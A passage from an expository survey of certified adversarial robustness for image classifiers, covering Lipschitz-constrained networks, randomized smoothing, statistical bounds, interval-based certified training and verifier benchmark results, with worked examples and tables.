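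LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (one number per pixel), with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore moves information between pixels by shifting. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in four directions, and undoes the multiplication. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

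The table gives percentages of test images. The last three columns are certified accuracies at ℓ2 radii, and "generated images" means the training set also included images made by a diffusion model.

| Data | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, generated images added | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
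| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, generated images added | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

Nearly all of these figures were higher than those of earlier Lipschitz networks. One exception was AOL, which certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255 without generated images, although its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

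Hu and colleagues also trained networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained separate models for a small and a large radius:

| Model | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet, 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
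| BRONet, generated images added | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt improves greatly on the earlier network at radius 1. At 36/255, its two-billion-parameter model certifies only half a percentage point more than BRONet does with generated images, and BRONet has less than a twentieth as many parameters. LipNeXt did not use generated images here, so adding them might widen the gap.

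Part of LipNeXt's speed comes from training in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that the Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline as well as on the network's design.

### What the guarantee costs

Critics usually object that these networks give up too much accuracy. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have long exceeded 80%, while the best LipNeXt model reaches 57%, or 41% when trained for the larger radius. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier Lipschitz networks often failed to fit even CIFAR-100 and that making them larger soon stopped helping.

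A limit on the slope does not by itself force a classifier to make mistakes. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes A and B are at least 2r apart, and define

g(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A)/2.

When x moves, its distance to a set changes by at most the distance moved, so g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Since g is at least r on every input in A and at most −r on every input in B, its sign classifies all of these inputs correctly with a certified radius of at least r. But computing g requires knowing every input in both classes, and a network has to learn g from a limited number of examples.

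Larger networks and more training data can both raise certified accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. The returns are steady, but this widening took about 16 times as many parameters. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 did not raise certified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

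Another objection is that nearly all of these certificates use the ℓ2 norm, and an ℓ2 certificate implies an ℓ∞ certificate only at a very small radius. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 0.65/255, which is less than one step of brightness. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, an evenly spread perturbation of length 1 changes each value by almost the same amount.

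The focus is on ℓ2 because orthogonal matrices preserve ℓ2 length while mixing all their inputs. The only square matrices that preserve ℓ∞ length reorder the entries and change some of their signs, so a layer of this kind can't combine two inputs. To combine inputs, a layer for ℓ∞ has to shrink some vectors. The certificate works with any measure of distance, though. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a text classifier by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) whose radius is measured in edits to the text, and certifying it also takes just one forward pass.

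Transformers are harder to fit into this approach, because the products inside attention have no limit on their slope. For example, the slope of t·t is 2t, which grows without bound as t does. Standard attention therefore has no global Lipschitz constant, although it has a local one on every ball. Researchers have proposed replacements that have a global constant, such as attention with scores based on distances or on normalised vectors. But according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, no known transformer has certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

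## What can be certified without looking inside the network?

Every method described so far uses the network's weights. Sometimes we don't have them, for example when a company offers a model only as an online service, and sometimes the network is too large or unusual for any verifier to handle. We can then only send inputs and see which class the network returns.

Such queries cannot certify the classifier itself, however many we make. As explained in the first section, a counterexample may always lie between the queried points, and without the weights we lack the knowledge of the function needed to rule one out.

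Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different classifier, built from the original one, which is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often when we add random noise to the input. A tiny region of class B has almost no effect on this vote. Moving the input slightly also changes the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, which limits how fast each class's share of the vote can change. This limit holds for any base classifier, so we know it without examining the network.

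### From votes to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius that Gaussian noise guarantees. The noise adds an independent normal random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to every input value. Suppose the base classifier returns A on noisy copies of x with a probability p above 1/2. The smoothed classifier then returns A at every point whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

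R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

The two-input network returns A above the line x2 = 0 and B below it. At x0 = (1, 0.5) with σ = 0.25, the line is two standard deviations away, so a noisy copy stays above it with probability Φ(2), about 0.977. The certified radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is the true radius. (Noise can also push x1 below zero, where the two scores may tie, but the probability is below 0.00004 and we ignore it.)

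For a real network we can't compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies of x, such as 100, and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify n new noisy copies and count how often the guessed class appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on the class's true probability that holds with confidence 1 − α, usually 99.9%.
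4. If the bound is above 1/2, put it into the formula in place of p and return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new samples because the guessed class may have won the first vote partly by luck, which would make its count in that vote too high. For the two-input network, 5,000 samples typically give a lower bound of about 0.97 and a radius of 0.47. With 100,000 samples the radius is about 0.49.

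This procedure assumes the worst case, in which a single rival class receives all the remaining votes. If we also know that no rival has a probability above q, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2. For p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 this is 0.77σ, compared with 0.25σ from p alone.

### Why the radius holds

Suppose we know only that the base classifier returns A with probability p around x. We want the classifier that satisfies this condition and returns B as often as possible around a shifted input x + δ.

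Such a classifier can assign B to a set of points with total probability 1 − p under the noise around x. It should choose the points that gain the most probability when the centre of the noise moves to x + δ. At a point z, the probability density is multiplied by

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²).

This depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore returns B beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and A on the near side. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics uses the same reasoning to find the best test between two hypotheses.)

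For the region beyond the boundary to have probability 1 − p, the boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift it is closer by ‖δ‖, so the probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

A's share of the vote stays above 1/2 until the centre reaches the boundary, at ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p). Since this is the worst case, every other base classifier with the same p gives A at least as large a share. For p = 0.977 and σ = 0.25, any shift of length 0.3 leaves A with at least 79% of the vote.

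The worst case is a possible classifier whose class changes just beyond R, so no method can certify a larger radius from p alone. Cohen and colleagues also show that for a two-class linear classifier, smoothing leaves every prediction unchanged and certifies the true radius. The same is true of the two-input network because its decision boundary is a straight line, even though its margin has creases.

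With other boundaries, the certified radius can be smaller than the true one. If the two-input network also returned B above x2 = 1, noisy copies of x0 could fall outside class A on either side. The probability of A would drop to 0.954 and the certified radius to 0.42, but the smoothed classifier's true radius would still be almost exactly 0.5.

We can also state this theorem as a Lipschitz certificate. After Cohen and colleagues' work, researchers proved that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for every base classifier. Dividing its value at x by 1/σ gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) again. In the previous section we had to compute L from the weights or build the network to satisfy it, but here σ determines L.

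### The number of samples limits the radius

Even if the base classifier returns A everywhere, a finite sample can't prove that p is exactly 1. When all n samples agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n). At 99.9% confidence this gives the following maximum radii:

| Samples | Lower bound on p | Maximum radius | At σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
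| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the certified radius than the one before. To certify much larger radii, we have to increase the noise level σ, but noisier images are harder to classify.

### Classifying noisy images

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the base classifier classifies the noisy copies correctly. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. Ordinary networks fail on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

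In 2022, Carlini and colleagues proposed using a diffusion model, a network trained to estimate the noise in an image, to remove the noise before classification. As *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes, the procedure selects the diffusion model's time step whose noise level matches σ, rescales the noisy image to match, and subtracts the estimated noise in a single step. Removing the noise over many steps, as diffusion models normally do, would be slow and accumulate errors. An ordinary classifier then receives the cleaned image. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

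The denoised image differs from the original by σ times the error in the noise estimate. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising and train the classifier on the resulting images.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level σ separately for each image. One smoothed classifier selects σ, and a second one uses it to classify the image. The certificate holds only where the selected σ doesn't change, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii.

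The table gives certified accuracy in percent at three ℓ2 radii. The 2025 results use 10,000 samples per image, and those of Cohen and colleagues use 100,000. All are at 99.9% confidence.

| Data | Method | σ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | chosen per radius | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| ImageNet | Denoising, tested by Sun and colleagues | 0.5 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0.0 |
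| ImageNet | Denoising, tested by Sun and colleagues | 1.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| ImageNet | Sun and colleagues | chosen per image | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |
| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues | chosen per radius | 74 | 64 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoising, tested by Sun and colleagues | 0.25 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoising, tested by Sun and colleagues | 0.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | chosen per radius | 62.8 | 46.6 | – |

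The zeros come from the sampling limit. With 10,000 samples, σ = 0.25 can't certify a radius above 0.80, and σ = 0.5 can't certify one above 1.60. Choosing σ per image covers all three radii with one classifier, but on ImageNet its figure at each radius is lower than that of the better fixed σ.

The highest ImageNet figures come from only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of four to five percentage points. On the same benchmark, Hedayatnia and colleagues list 68% and 59% at radii 0.5 and 1.0 for the classifier retrained by Carlini and colleagues. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

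Smoothing is still well ahead of the deterministic LipNeXt, whose largest model certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1. Part of this lead comes from smoothing's ability to use large pretrained models unchanged, including a denoiser with 552 million parameters. But the noise reduces clean accuracy. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), the large BEiT classifier that researchers often use for these tests is right on 88.6% of unperturbed validation images. Sun and colleagues measured 74.4% for a smoothed BEiT with denoising at σ = 0.5.

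### Thousands of passes and a small chance of error

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds in 2019. Sun and colleagues still needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a tenth as many samples and a newer graphics card. Predicting a class without certifying a radius is much faster. Cohen and colleagues made ImageNet predictions with 100 samples in 0.15 seconds each, though the procedure abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 1% with 10,000 samples.

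*RRISE* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the computation needed for a certificate, such as stopping once the estimated radius is stable, using fewer samples on easy inputs, or reusing results from a related classifier. These methods reduce the average number of samples but still need many passes through the network.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these passes by approximating the network with a linear function around x, working out how the noise would affect its scores, and sampling from the resulting distribution. The paper reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. However, its confidence interval covers only the error from sampling this approximate distribution. At σ = 0.25, noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 14, and a linear approximation at x may be poor that far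 away. If the approximation overestimates p, the certified radius can be too large.

The ordinary procedure also has a small chance of error. At α = 0.001, each call returns a false radius with probability at most 0.1%, so we should expect at most ten false radii in 10,000 calls. If all samples agree, reducing α to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius, although Hu and colleagues argue that reducing the risk takes many more. No finite number of samples brings the risk to zero, and they argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses that need absolute guarantees.

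### Why the ℓ∞ radius is small

Cohen and colleagues prove that if we know only the vote probabilities, the provably safe perturbations form exactly an ℓ2 ball of radius R. The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside has radius R/√d for d input values, so the ℓ∞ guarantee is as weak as the one from the ℓ2 Lipschitz certificates in the previous section. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 1 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 4.6/255, and for larger images the ℓ∞ radius is smaller.

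Higher resolution doesn't have to shrink the ℓ∞ radius. If each pixel of a 56 × 56 image becomes a block of 16 pixels, averaging over each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the classifier can tolerate four times as much noise and R becomes four times as large. Because √d also grows by a factor of four, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Researchers have developed other noise distributions for other norms, but with Gaussian noise, a larger ℓ∞ radius would require more information about the base classifier than its votes.

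### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

*Position* (2025) notes that smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the model. In an earlier example, a spike added to the two-input network made it return B in a strip 0.0002 wide at x2 = 0.3. The strip lowers the probability of A at x0 by only about 0.0002, so the smoothed classifier's certified radius is still 0.499, although the base classifier has a counterexample at distance 0.2. The certificate is correct for the smoothed classifier, but it does not apply to a deployed system that runs the base classifier once on each input.

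A system that deploys the smoothed classifier can only approximate it by sampling, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this. At (1, 0.05), well inside the certified ball, the smoothed version of the two-input network still returns A, but with only 58% of the vote. With 100 samples, the prediction procedure would abstain about 96% of the time. An attacker can therefore often make the procedure abstain without leaving the ball, although the chance of forcing a wrong answer there is at most α per prediction.

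### Bounds on how often a classifier fails

Other statistical methods keep the original classifier and bound how often it fails under a chosen distribution. Suppose we draw 100,000 random points from the ball and the classifier returns A at all of them. We can then be 99.9% confident that it returns another class on at most 0.007% of the ball, though the ball may still contain a counterexample.

When the input has many dimensions, random points can be very far from the worst case. The earlier linear margin, with 784 pixels each weighted 0.01 and a value of 1 at x0, has a true ℓ∞ radius of about 0.13. In a ball of radius 0.2, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by 1.57, so the input isn't robust. But random perturbations mostly cancel out across pixels and change the margin by only about 0.03. A counterexample is 31 standard deviations away, so no feasible number of random samples would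 find one. Smoothing also relies on random samples, but its theorem converts the vote into a claim about every point within the certified radius.

Conformal methods use the ranks of sampled values. If we draw 999 random inputs from the ball and one more in the same way, the new input's margin is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it falls below the tenth-smallest of the first 999 margins with probability at most 1%. This bound holds for any network whose scores we can observe, but only for new inputs drawn from the same distribution, so it does not cover an input chosen by an attacker.

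NNV and n2v, two of the 2026 competition tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, offer conformal methods alongside their exact ones. NNV's developers say its conformal method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Another tool, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box and searches for its extreme outputs. It reports a property as proved if no output in the range it finds would violate the property. The search may miss part of the true range, so the developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

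*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) combines conformal calibration with smoothing. It replaces the slow certificate with a fast test, such as whether the top score exceeds a threshold. A false approval occurs when the test accepts an input whose class an attacker has changed. The method uses a sample of unlabelled inputs to set the threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs lead to false approvals.

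The smoothing theorem extends this guarantee to perturbed inputs. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.14 can raise a failure rate of 2.7% to at most 5%. One version of the method calibrates the test to 2.7% on noisy copies of unperturbed inputs, so that the failure rate is guaranteed to stay at or below 5% under attacks of up to that length.

On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the fast test accepted 56.1% of the images using one pass per image, plus 50 to choose the class. Ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% using a total of 2,000 passes per image. Both shares include misclassified images. When the slow certificate also checked the images that the fast test rejected, the two together accepted 72.4% using an average of 829 passes per image.

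The 5% limit in Zargarbashi and colleagues' method applies to the average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, so the false approvals may be concentrated in one class or kind of image. An attacker who can choose which image to perturb may be able to pick from those. In ordinary smoothing, by contrast, α limits the chance of error for each input, and that chance comes only from the noise samples.

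## Can a network be trained so that its robustness is easy to prove?

Several methods in the earlier sections work well only on networks trained for them. A penalty on curvature enlarges quadratic certificates, orthogonal layers keep the Lipschitz constant at 1, and smoothing needs a base classifier that can handle noise. In each case, training makes the proof method's assumption true or nearly true. Certified training does the same for a verifier's bounds on a ball by computing the bound for every training image and adjusting the weights to improve it.

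Most of this work uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps a separate range for each neuron. IBP proved robustness out to only half the true radius for the two-input network, yet *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that it has been central to all recent leading methods for certified training.

### Training on a bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network does on an example. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin. This loss is close to zero when the margin is large and positive, and it grows as the margin falls.

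For a robust network, we would like to minimise the worst-case loss, which is the loss at the smallest margin in the ball. Computing it exactly would mean solving a complete verification query for every image at every training step, so researchers use substitutes. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point that PGD finds, which is never above the true worst case. Certified training uses the loss at a lower bound on the margin, which is never below it. Kaulen and colleagues call these the adversarial loss and the verified loss. For the two-input network at ε = 0.4, they are:

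| Loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial, if PGD finds the minimum | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Verified, with IBP | −0.6 | 1.04 |

To see what training on the verified loss does, let the weight of x1 vary. Call it c, so that the scores are ReLU(c·x1 + x2) and ReLU(c·x1 − x2). The original network has c = 1. For any c of at least 0, the class still changes at x2 = 0, so the predictions and the true radius stay the same. But for c between 1/14 and 1, IBP's lower bound on the margin is

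0.2 − 0.8c.

Lowering c raises this bound, because x1 widens the ranges of both scores even though its effects largely cancel in the margin. The bound becomes positive when c falls below 0.25 and peaks at 0.143 when c = 1/14. At that value, the second ReLU's input is never above zero, so the neuron is stable and IBP's bound equals the true minimum. If c were the only adjustable weight and this were the only training example, training would stop at c = 1/14.

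Interval training therefore tends to produce tight ranges and stable neurons. The width of a range depends on the absolute values of the weights, so the verified loss penalises weights whose effects would cancel later. It also pushes down the upper limit of a rival's score, which can switch neurons off throughout the ball. In the example, interval training reduces the margin at x0 from 1 to 0.57, which raises the ordinary loss from 0.31 to 0.45. No prediction changes here, but in a large network that has to fit many images, the same pressure can cause mistakes.

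### Why ε starts at zero

At the start of training, the weights are random and the ranges grow quickly from layer to layer. Suppose each neuron has 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.03 or −0.03. The absolute weights sum to 30, so each layer can make the ranges 30 times as wide, and three layers can make them 27,000 times as wide. The values themselves stay about the same size, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. With ranges this wide, the verified loss depends little on the image, and the easiest way to reduce it is to shrink all the weights towards zero.

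Training therefore usually begins with a few passes through the data (epochs) on the ordinary loss. Then ε rises gradually from zero, where the verified loss equals the ordinary one, to its final value. In the schedule that Kaulen and colleagues use, ε grows exponentially for the first quarter of this ramp-up and linearly after that. The original version of interval training, from 2018, also combined the two losses as

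κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss,

and lowered κ from 1 to 0 as ε grew. It needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs. Later researchers shortened the ramp-up by starting from smaller random weights and penalising both exploding ranges and an imbalance between neurons that are on and off.

### Mixing in adversarial training

IBP's bound can be far below the true minimum, so a network trained on it alone loses accuracy because it is trained against worst cases that no allowed perturbation can produce. Two newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, reduce this problem by also using an adversarial attack during training.

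SABR uses PGD to find a point in the ball where the loss is high, then propagates intervals only for a box there whose radius is a fraction τ of the ball's. For the two-input network at ε = 0.4 and τ = 0.25, the box could be centred at (1, 0.2) with radius 0.1. IBP's lower bound on this box is 0, between its bound of −0.6 for the whole ball and the true minimum of 0.2.

MTL-IBP computes both losses for the whole ball and minimises

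α × verified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss.

In the same example this gives 0.82 for α = 0.5 and 0.64 for α = 0.1, compared with a true worst-case loss of 0.60. Neither method's loss is a valid bound on the worst-case loss, because SABR ignores most of the ball and the attack in MTL-IBP can miss the worst point. The certificates are still valid because they come from a sound verifier after training.

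MTL-IBP is pure adversarial training at α = 0 and pure interval training at α = 1. A larger α usually makes the network easier to certify but lowers its clean accuracy. The best value depends strongly on the radius. In the CIFAR-10 settings that Kaulen and colleagues list among their best, α was about 0.001 to 0.002 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and 0.22 to 0.5 (the largest value they allowed) at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.001 can matter, because the verified loss is very large when the ranges are wide.

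### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

CROWN and DeepPoly usually give tighter bounds than IBP, which does poorly at certifying networks with ordinary training. Yet *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) found that none of the tighter relaxations it tested consistently trained better networks than IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that training with IBP also leads to higher clean accuracy than training with DeepPoly.

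One explanation is that some tighter bounds jump when the weights change slightly. For example, CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with a line. If the neuron's input ranges from −1 to u, CROWN's usual rule gives this line slope 0 when u is below 1 and slope 1 when u is above 1. If a tiny change in the weights moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower bound on the neuron's output drops from 0 to −1. The gradient used in training does not reflect this jump. IBP's lower bound stays at 0 for both values of u.

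*On the Paradox of Certified Training* also found that some relaxations are sensitive, meaning that the loss bends sharply as the weights change. A gradient step can then overshoot or end in a poor local minimum. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* proposes smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise so that tight relaxations become usable in training.

These explanations imply that looseness is not what makes IBP useful, and the results of SABR and MTL-IBP support this. Both bring the loss closer to the true worst case while keeping IBP's well-behaved bounds, and they do better than plain IBP at small radii. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that computes the hidden neurons' ranges with IBP and uses CROWN only for the final output, is also consistent with this. Kaulen and colleagues found that it beat IBP on both clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the best settings had replaced the CROWN part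 almost entirely with IBP by the end of the ramp-up.

### When verification becomes the bottleneck

Interval training makes proofs easier, but the best recent networks still strain complete verifiers. For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

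| Data, ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

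In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, and these took about 830 hours of computing. At 2/255, the timeouts make it unclear which of the two networks is more robust. CNN-7 is correct and robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of images, and the wide network on between 60.28% and 74.61%.

Kaulen concludes in the benchmark's description that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck, since better training has limited practical value if proving the results takes too much computation. The figures support this at 2/255 but not at 8/255. Even if every timed-out image at 8/255 were robust, CNN-7's certified accuracy would rise only to 36.83%.

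The mixed methods gain accuracy at 2/255 partly by leaving more work to the verifier. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained a published MTL-IBP network for this radius, CROWN alone certified 50.1% of the test images, whereas the original paper had reported 63.2% with a complete verifier. In Kaulen and colleagues' experiments at this radius, complete verification took an average of 7 seconds per image for networks trained on intervals alone (IBP), 47 for MTL-IBP and 52 for SABR.

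Longer time limits bring diminishing returns. Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 to 208 hours and still identified most of the same best settings. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend training networks that are cheap to verify, instead of using ever longer limits to gain a few more certificates. (Kaulen is the lead author of that paper as well as the benchmark's proposer, so the two sources are not independent.)

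### Does the random seed matter?

Le and Cao found a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points in certified share across MNIST networks with different random seeds, but this figure depends partly on the choice of radius. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so networks whose typical certified radii differ by only 0.001 can have very different certified shares at a radius in between.

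Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks trained to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Across ten networks with about 84% accuracy, the standard deviation in certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. They also split the 100 test images for each task into halves to check whether a seed that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 for MNIST, but fell as low as 0.311 for the Mars images. Picking the seed with the best certified result may therefore bring little benefit on new images.

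All of these networks had ordinary training, with no term for robustness. Le and Cao compare this variation with the improvements reported in eleven papers, but those papers are about methods designed to raise certified robustness, so the comparison doesn't show that the improvements are noise. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their interval-based networks with three seeds and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. Three seeds are few, but this suggests that certified training makes the result depend much less on the random seed. A gain of half a point between two certified training methods is still weak evidence that one is better.

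### How much of the progress is tuning?

Papers on certified training usually report one trained network per method. But each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so the results in two papers may differ only because their networks balance the two differently. Kaulen and colleagues instead compare each method's Pareto front, the set of its results for which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other.

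The same automatic search tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, with 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark. It chose the learning rate, ramp-up length, training radius and mixing coefficients together. It used fast incomplete verifiers to compare settings, and α,β-CROWN then checked the best ones. The table compares results from earlier papers with selected points on the new fronts for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The earlier figures for IBP and CROWN-IBP come from incomplete verifiers, so part of the rise in their certified accuracy may be due to the complete verifier used on the retuned networks.

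| Method | 2/255, earlier | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, earlier | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 52.6 / 35.1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 76.8 / 59.9 | 46.3 / 33.4 | 55.1 / 33.8 |
| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 80.0 / 64.0 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 55.3 / 34.5 |

The newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, still clearly outperform IBP and CROWN-IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255. SABR does best when clean accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP reaches slightly higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, each of the four methods achieves some of the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, and the differences are small, so much of the apparent progress there came from tuning. Earlier results for IBP and CROWN-IBP were weak partly because researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the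 ordinary to the verified loss.

The retuned figures are too optimistic. To match earlier papers, Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the test set, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a validation set made from a fifth of the training images, the resulting fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Published results tuned on the test set therefore overstate how well these methods work on new images.

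### Does certified robustness have to cost accuracy?

Ordinary networks classify over 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The best network in the competition benchmark reached 85.37% at 2/255, and none reached 58% at 8/255.

No classifier can be correct and robust at two inputs from different classes that are less than 2ε apart, because the ε-balls around them overlap. Suppose the closest two images from different classes are 0.5 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. At ε = 0.1, no balls from different classes overlap, so some classifier is correct and robust on every image. At ε = 0.3, the balls around those two images overlap, so every classifier is incorrect or not robust on at least one of them.

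Using intervals doesn't make a loss of accuracy unavoidable either. Any continuous function on a bounded domain can be approximated closely by a ReLU network with nearly exact interval bounds (see the section on neuron bounds). But that network might be enormous, and training might never find it. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* argues that loose bounds restrict the network more than robustness requires, so a more precise bound could improve both standard and certified accuracy if the training loss remained easy to optimise.

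The results at 2/255 are consistent with this. An IBP network from 2021 had a clean accuracy of 66.8% and a certified accuracy of 52.9%, while the CNN-7 in the 2026 benchmark reached 83.5% and 66.0%. At least part of the earlier loss therefore came from the training method. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 48.9% to 57.2% over the same period, but certified accuracy stayed at about 35%. Nobody has shown whether a better training method could raise it.

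## How well do verifiers perform, and can their answers be trusted?

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each uses its own networks, computers and time limits. The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, removes most of these differences. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total, most of them about some form of local robustness.

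### Scores in 2026

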